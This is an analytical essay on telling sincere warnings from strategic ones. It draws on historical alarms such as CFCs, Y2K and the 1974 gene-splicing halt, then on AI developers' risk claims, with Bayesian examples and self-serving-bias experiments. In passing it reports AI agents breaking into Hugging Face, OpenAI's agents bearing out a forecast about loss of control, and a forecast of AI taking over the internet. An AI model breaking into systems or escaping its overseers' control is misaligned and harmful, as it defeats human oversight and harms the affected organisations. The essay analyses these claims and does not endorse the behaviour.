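Other evidence favours the sceptics. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the $100 billion that Americans spent. But it also reports that tests in late 1999 put the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, at 0.001 percent, when forecasters a year earlier had expected 2 to 3 percent. Anderson checked Cambridge University's systems and found that none of the bugs would have seriously disrupted the university if everyone had ignored them until January. He also noticed that journalists had given his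 earlier warnings massive coverage but found his reassurance boring. Nobody has properly evaluated the whole programme, and Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale*, point out that the companies and governments that championed precaution in this episode routinely opposed it on global warming. One plausible reason is that a computer failure would have hurt the company that allowed it.

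### The biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in animals into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another scientist, Robert Pollack, called Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg put off the experiment.

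In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them, and the other added DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the halt with rules that matched laboratory containment to the guessed danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them.

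The halt lasted seven months and covered the signers' own laboratories, in a field where scientists get little credit for being second to a discovery. Nobody is known to have broken it. Berg's sincerity is hard to doubt because he had stopped his own experiment three years before he asked anyone else to stop, when the public wasn't watching.

The scientists whose 1974 letter called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments had interests of their own. Regulating themselves could keep Congress from imposing stricter rules, and in 1977 many biologists lobbied against bills that would have imposed them. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference also kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. Two of the letter's signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented a basic method of gene splicing. Stanford applied to patent it four months after the letter appeared,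 and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. But the halt delayed commercial use of the method and did not promote it.

The epidemics feared from recombinant DNA did not come. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and reported in 1979 that this was a very poor way to infect them. The National Institutes of Health had by then begun to relax its guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the letter raising the alarm, was calling it a mistake by 1977. As with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the warning came before anyone had evidence of harm. As far as anyone can tell, the biologists' rules prevented little harm, but they gave scientists time to run experiments that showed how small the danger was.

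### Marking the tests

Scoring the tests requires knowing the right answers. The evidence supports calling Brown and the Edison companies strategic, the Air Force mostly sincere and the biologists sincere. The firms that sold year 2000 repairs count as strategic, though people like de Jager do not. DuPont's change of position counts as strategic because it came when limits would help the company. As for whether the warnings were true, only the ozone danger was as large as the warners said. Alternating current was a manageable hazard, the missile gap did not exist, and the biologists' fears have not come true. The year 2000 danger is still in dispute, so that case is scored only on motive.

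Each test crudely classes a warner as strategic, and the danger as exaggerated, if the warner gained, made no visible sacrifice, acted inconsistently or got no support from outsiders. The opposite findings point to a sincere warner and a real danger. Most of the judgments about motive rest on private letters and other insider evidence, so that evidence cannot also be tested against them. The table cells show what each test got right.

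| Case | Did the warner gain? | Did it visibly pay? | Was it consistent? | Did outside checks support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating current | Motive and truth | Motive and truth | Motive and truth | Motive and truth |
| Missile gap | Truth | Truth | Motive | Truth |
| DuPont and CFCs | Motive | Truth | Motive | Truth |
| Year 2000 (motive only) | Motive | Motive | Motive | Motive |
| Gene-splicing halt | Motive | Motive | Motive | Truth |
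| **Right on motive** | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **Right on truth** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The consistency test did best on motive and worst on truth, and outside checks did the reverse. The visible-cost test did no better than giving the same answer every time. Calling every warner strategic would also score 3 of 5 on motive, and calling every danger exaggerated would score 3 of 4 on truth. The visible-cost test wrongly rated DuPont as sincere because the company seemed to give up a major product, which is why the test has to subtract what the warner gets back from the cost.

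These scores are less reliable than they look, because two of the columns partly use the same evidence for the test result and for the answer it is scored against. The letters that reveal a motive often reveal the inconsistency too, and the satellites that confirmed or refuted a danger also settled what the truth was. The outside checks also took nearly four years for the missile gap, about five for gene splicing and thirteen for CFCs, so that column would have been almost empty in the month of the warning.

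One disputed judgement can also change the tests' ranking. If DuPont's scientists had simply persuaded its managers, the company was sincere, and the scores on motive become 3, 4, 4 and 3 out of 5. The perfect score could also be luck, since random guessing would get all five motives right one time in 32, and with four such tests there would be a 12 percent chance of at least one perfect score.

The five cases are also not a fair sample. They are famous, and false alarms become famous more easily than warnings that led to a quiet repair. They leave out companies that never warned, such as the asbestos makers who hid what they knew about lung disease. One failure is enough to show that a test can fail, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often it will.

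### Where AI companies differ

Edison's side warned about a competitor's product, and the repair firms warned about other people's old computers. Anthropic and OpenAI warn about their own products and then sell them with safeguards added. This gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger, as the repair firms had, along with an ordinary manufacturer's reason to reassure customers.

AI developers have no substitute to sell as DuPont did, and the nearest equivalent is a filtered or better-controlled model. DuPont's history suggests that if a developer resists a limit for years and then supports it in the quarter when its own compliant model is ready, the timing is evidence of a commercial motive. Claude Fable was on sale in June 2026, five months before Amodei set out his principles for a federal law, but Anthropic, unlike DuPont, had been asking for some form of regulation since at least 2023.

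The biologists are the most flattering comparison for AI developers and the least exact. They were mostly academics funded by public grants, they were few enough to meet in one conference centre, and one agency could cut off funding to almost anyone in the United States who cheated. They put off a few kinds of experiment for seven months. Anthropic has some $895 billion of commitments to meet, and its rivals have no common funder who could enforce a pause. A halt on the biologists' terms would cost Anthropic far more, so halting would be stronger evidence of sincerity, and its failure to halt is weaker evidence of insincerity.

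AI danger claims also differ in how well outsiders can check them. Satellites could count missile launchers, aircraft could measure chlorine, and forecasts about the Y2K bug could be checked on a known date. AISI can use simulated networks to test what a model can do today, but not to check a forecast about swarms of agents. Measurements took thirteen years to settle the argument over CFCs, while the window Amodei gave for a takeover of the internet ends in nine months.

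## If the developer is sincere, is its warning true?

As the older alarms show, a warner's motive is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. Both sincere and strategic warnings can be right or wrong.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or much smaller |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | Elihu Thomson, who advised against selling alternating current until he could protect customers from a transformer fault | The biologists who halted gene-splicing experiments, and the Air Force on the missile gap |
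| **Strategic** | DuPont, which backed limits on CFCs when it was ready to sell substitutes | Harold Brown, who wanted to outlaw Westinghouse's alternating current |

Someone who believed every sincere warning and dismissed every strategic one would have been wrong about the biologists, the Air Force and DuPont. Believing the biologists delayed a few kinds of experiment for seven months, but dismissing DuPont would have kept CFCs on sale while the ozone layer thinned.

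A sincere developer can also be right about one claim and wrong about another. Amodei could have believed everything in his September essay and been right only about the break-in.

### Judging a claim by its origin

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of calling a claim true or false because of where it came from. Suppose a roofer looking for work tells a homeowner that the roof leaks. The homeowner has little reason to take the roofer's word, but the roof may still leak, so the homeowner should check the attic.

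*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts on X after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In them, critics accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and argued that the funding showed the concerns were unfounded. But a campaign's funding is not evidence of whether AI agents can take over a network. Johnston replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks for reasons of their own. That may be true, but their motives are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

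A claim's origin is fair evidence when the listener has only the speaker's word. The listener needs to know how often this speaker would warn of a danger that didn't exist, and a speaker who profits from warnings may do so more often.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous in some particular way. A sincere developer warns about 90 percent of dangerous models and, by honest mistake, 30 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 such models, it would issue warnings for 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 24 of the 80 harmless ones. So 18 of its 42 warnings would be correct, and a warning raises the observer's belief to 43 percent. A warning from a strategic developer that always warns leaves the belief at 20 percent, because the developer would issue it whether or not the model was dangerous.

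Suppose that an outside test catches 90 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless models. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 82 percent, whoever built it. The table combines the developer's warning with the test.

| Who warned | No outside test | Test confirms the danger | Test finds nothing |
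|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere developer | 43% | 93% | 7% |
| A developer that always warns | 20% | 82% | 3% |

An observer should put far more trust in a strategic warning that passes the test than in a sincere one that fails it. This comparison assumes that the tester and the developer make mistakes independently.

If an observer thought a danger was 20 percent likely before a developer warned of it, learning that the warning was hype should return the estimate to 20 percent, not to zero. Hype would be evidence against the danger only if the developer warned more often when the danger was unreal. Suppose a company hides some real dangers for fear of lawsuits and advertises imaginary ones, so that it warns of 60 percent of real dangers and 90 percent of unreal ones. Its warning would lower the observer's estimate from 20 to 14 percent.

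The example also shows the limits of investigating motive. An observer who initially thought the developer equally likely to be sincere or strategic should put the probability of danger at 27 percent after hearing the warning. Proof of sincerity would raise that to 43 percent, and proof of strategy would lower it to 20. Evidence of motive, such as leaked mail or forgone revenue, could not move the estimate outside that range, but a good test of the danger itself could.

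No such test can check a forecast of catastrophe, so listeners depend more on the forecaster's word, and even a sincere forecaster may often be wrong. If a sincere developer warned of 60 percent of the disasters that were never going to happen, instead of 30 percent, its warning would raise a listener's estimate of the chance of disaster from 20 percent to only 27 percent.

### How an interest can produce a sincere belief

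A sincere developer's error rate may depend on what it stands to gain, because people tend to believe what suits them. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviewed experiments on this "self-serving bias", many of them based on the same lawsuit.

The experimenters gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a bonus for a close guess. On average, the motorcyclists guessed almost twice as much as the drivers. Neither side had reason to lie, so the students apparently believed their guesses.

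*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading it and making their guesses. The pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the award and were less likely to settle. Knowing their side therefore seems to bias how people weigh the evidence as they read it. An engineer who joins an AI company and then studies the danger is in a similar position to the students who learned their roles first.

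Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. When they weighed the new data against the old, they found the hypothesis of no effect the most credible. They still judged the replication successful, because the overall pattern matched and because the students' lopsided weighing of the arguments explained the fall in settlements.

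*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to reduce the bias. The experiment gave the lawsuit to 98 business students and asked about half of the 49 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among the other pairs, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by about $21,800 on average, and 35 percent failed to settle. Among the pairs who made the lists, the gap was about $4,700 and only 4 percent failed to settle. In earlier work, telling students about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune.

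If AI developers are like these students, a chief executive who admits a conflict of interest has not corrected for it. A developer could do more by publishing, with each warning, the best reasons to think it is wrong. Outsiders could then judge whether those reasons were serious.

Unlike the lawsuit experiments, which assigned people a side, *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether the prospect of persuading someone is enough to change a belief. Its 288 participants took an intelligence test. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" that they had done well, in short face-to-face meetings. Before any meeting, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a random group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates.

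Since two of every four people must be in the top two, accurate estimates would average 50 percent. Participants who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 percent, and the others averaged 57.8 percent. This gap of about four points lost statistical significance when the researchers removed one person who had estimated 5 percent, so they repeated the experiment with 400 new people. The second gap was larger, 60.8 percent against 54.4 percent.

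Schwardmann and van der Weele also found that employers gave more confident participants higher ratings. They gave participants feedback that was sometimes wrong by chance, which made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. For each extra percentage point of confidence, employers rated a participant's chances 0.32 points higher. In a separate study by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), participants also became overconfident when they expected to persuade others. When participants could look for information about their performance, they did so in ways that tended to bring good news.

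According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, people who deceive themselves seem to need to believe something and its opposite at the same time. Someone who searches in that biased way, looking only for welcome evidence, avoids this problem because they never form the unwelcome belief. A developer's staff could likewise hold a convenient belief without anyone at the company lying.

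Practice in arguing does not remove the effect. Schwardmann, van der Weele and the economist Egon Tripodi surveyed 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random 15 minutes before a debate. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*. On a scale from 0 to 100, debaters who had to argue for a motion were about seven points more inclined to believe facts that supported it than those who had to argue against it. The gap remained in every check, though Brunetti and colleagues did not run new debates. They also found that people arguing for a motion shifted by about nine points, while people arguing against one hardly shifted.

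People who argue a case and then have to judge it face a similar problem. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes an auditor who persuades a client to keep the firm on, then writes a report on whether the client can stay in business. While writing the report, the auditor more easily recalls the reasons used in the sales pitch. AI developers also argue a case and then judge it when they ask the public to believe in a danger and then write the risk report on their own model.

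These experiments show that self-interest can shift an honest belief, but the shifts in the later ones were only about four to nine points. An effect of that size can't explain why Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Years of public advocacy might shift beliefs more than 15 minutes of preparation, but nobody has measured that for AI companies.

The experiments also don't show which way a developer's beliefs would shift. Self-interest could lead its staff to believe that AI is powerful and dangerous, that their own model is safe, or that the world needs their company to build powerful AI first. The last belief would suit Anthropic and OpenAI best, whether the danger is large or small, so it deserves the most suspicion even when people hold it sincerely.

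### What three arguments about motive can show

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, written two days after Coxon's resignation, David Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders are sincere and that their alarm is not just marketing hype, but argues that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". His reason is that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, whose members he thinks have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues rather than impartial experts.

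This too is an argument from origin, and it is a fair objection to treating the number of worried people as evidence. If membership in a community leads people to expect catastrophe whether or not it is coming, a thousand worried members are little better evidence than one. But the argument doesn't weaken evidence that others can check, such as AISI's results for Claude Mythos, which don't depend on what Anthropic's staff read online.

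Karpf's argument also doesn't account for everyone who is worried. Alexander points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Both men had long careers in the field before the Rationalist community existed. They could still be wrong, but Karpf would need a different explanation for their views.

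Alexander argues against the claim that the warnings are a corporate plot. He cites records of early concern and worried researchers outside the companies, and adds that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. This last argument makes a plot less likely, but companies do sometimes follow foolish plans. If all three arguments succeed, they show that the companies did not invent the fear to make money. They don't show that the fear is justified, though the researchers' opinions are modest evidence that it is.

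Some of Alexander's evidence supports Karpf. Amodei's worry in 2013 is good evidence that he was sincere, but he cannot have based it on systems like Claude, which did not yet exist. If he formed his belief first and interpreted the later evidence in light of it, that evidence may have had little chance of changing his mind. In his favour, OpenAI's agents later bore out his forecast about control.

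Alexander also describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the work was too dangerous to release. This is strong evidence of sincerity, but someone who warns that often will give more false alarms, so each warning is weaker evidence of real danger.

David Sacks instead accuses Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules. A company could do this while believing its own warnings, so his charge doesn't require Anthropic to be insincere. If he is right, lawmakers should look harder at the rules Anthropic proposes and at who pays for them. His charge has no bearing on what Mythos can do or on whether agents broke into Hugging Face. President Trump went further and called the risk a hoax. That is a claim about the danger itself, and evidence of self-interest can't support it.

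### When motive matters

A developer's motive matters most when outsiders can't see the evidence. Readers of METR's redacted October assessment, for example, have to trust both METR and Anthropic. In the numerical example, the same warning with no outside test had a 43 percent chance of being true if it came from a sincere developer and a 20 percent chance if it came from one that always warns. If the British parliamentary committee gets the full report it asked for, its members can rely less on their opinion of Anthropic.

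Motive also matters when a government decides how much authority to give a company. Suppose a law lets developers certify their own dangerous models as safe, and a sincere company would wrongly certify 2 percent of them and a strategic one 20 percent. A regulator who is 70 percent sure that a company is sincere should expect it to certify 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 percent, and 6 of those 7.4 points come from the chance that it is strategic. Being fairly confident that a company is sincere is therefore a poor reason to let it certify its own models. If its warnings are true, wrong certifications would do more harm, so the company can't cite the size of the danger as a reason to trust it.

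Critics who disagree about the danger can agree that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that Trump is wrong to think AI needs no regulation, but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agrees about the companies but doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate them either, so he wants to slow the construction of data centres instead. Distrust of a company's motives doesn't settle who should have authority over AI, because the motives and competence of whoever holds it instead need checking too.

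The third use of motive is to predict what a company will do. Sincerity is less reassuring here than it sounds, because a developer that believes in the danger may race for that reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander has defended. Under the plan, careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks that in practice this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for winning the race.

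Karpf predicted that the companies would abandon any promise as soon as it became inconvenient and would never restrain themselves. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause fits his prediction, but its six-week training delay does not.

Under the plan that Buterin criticises, a sincere company and one that cares only about income would both build quickly. Once ahead, the income-seeking company would sell its best model as soon as customers would pay for it, while the sincere one would hold the model back and move staff and computing power to safety work. Holding a model back is weak evidence of sincerity on its own, so outsiders should look at how the company uses its computing power. If Anthropic is following the plan sincerely, the share of its research computing that goes to safety, about 6 percent in one week of July 2026, should rise sharply once it has a clear lead.
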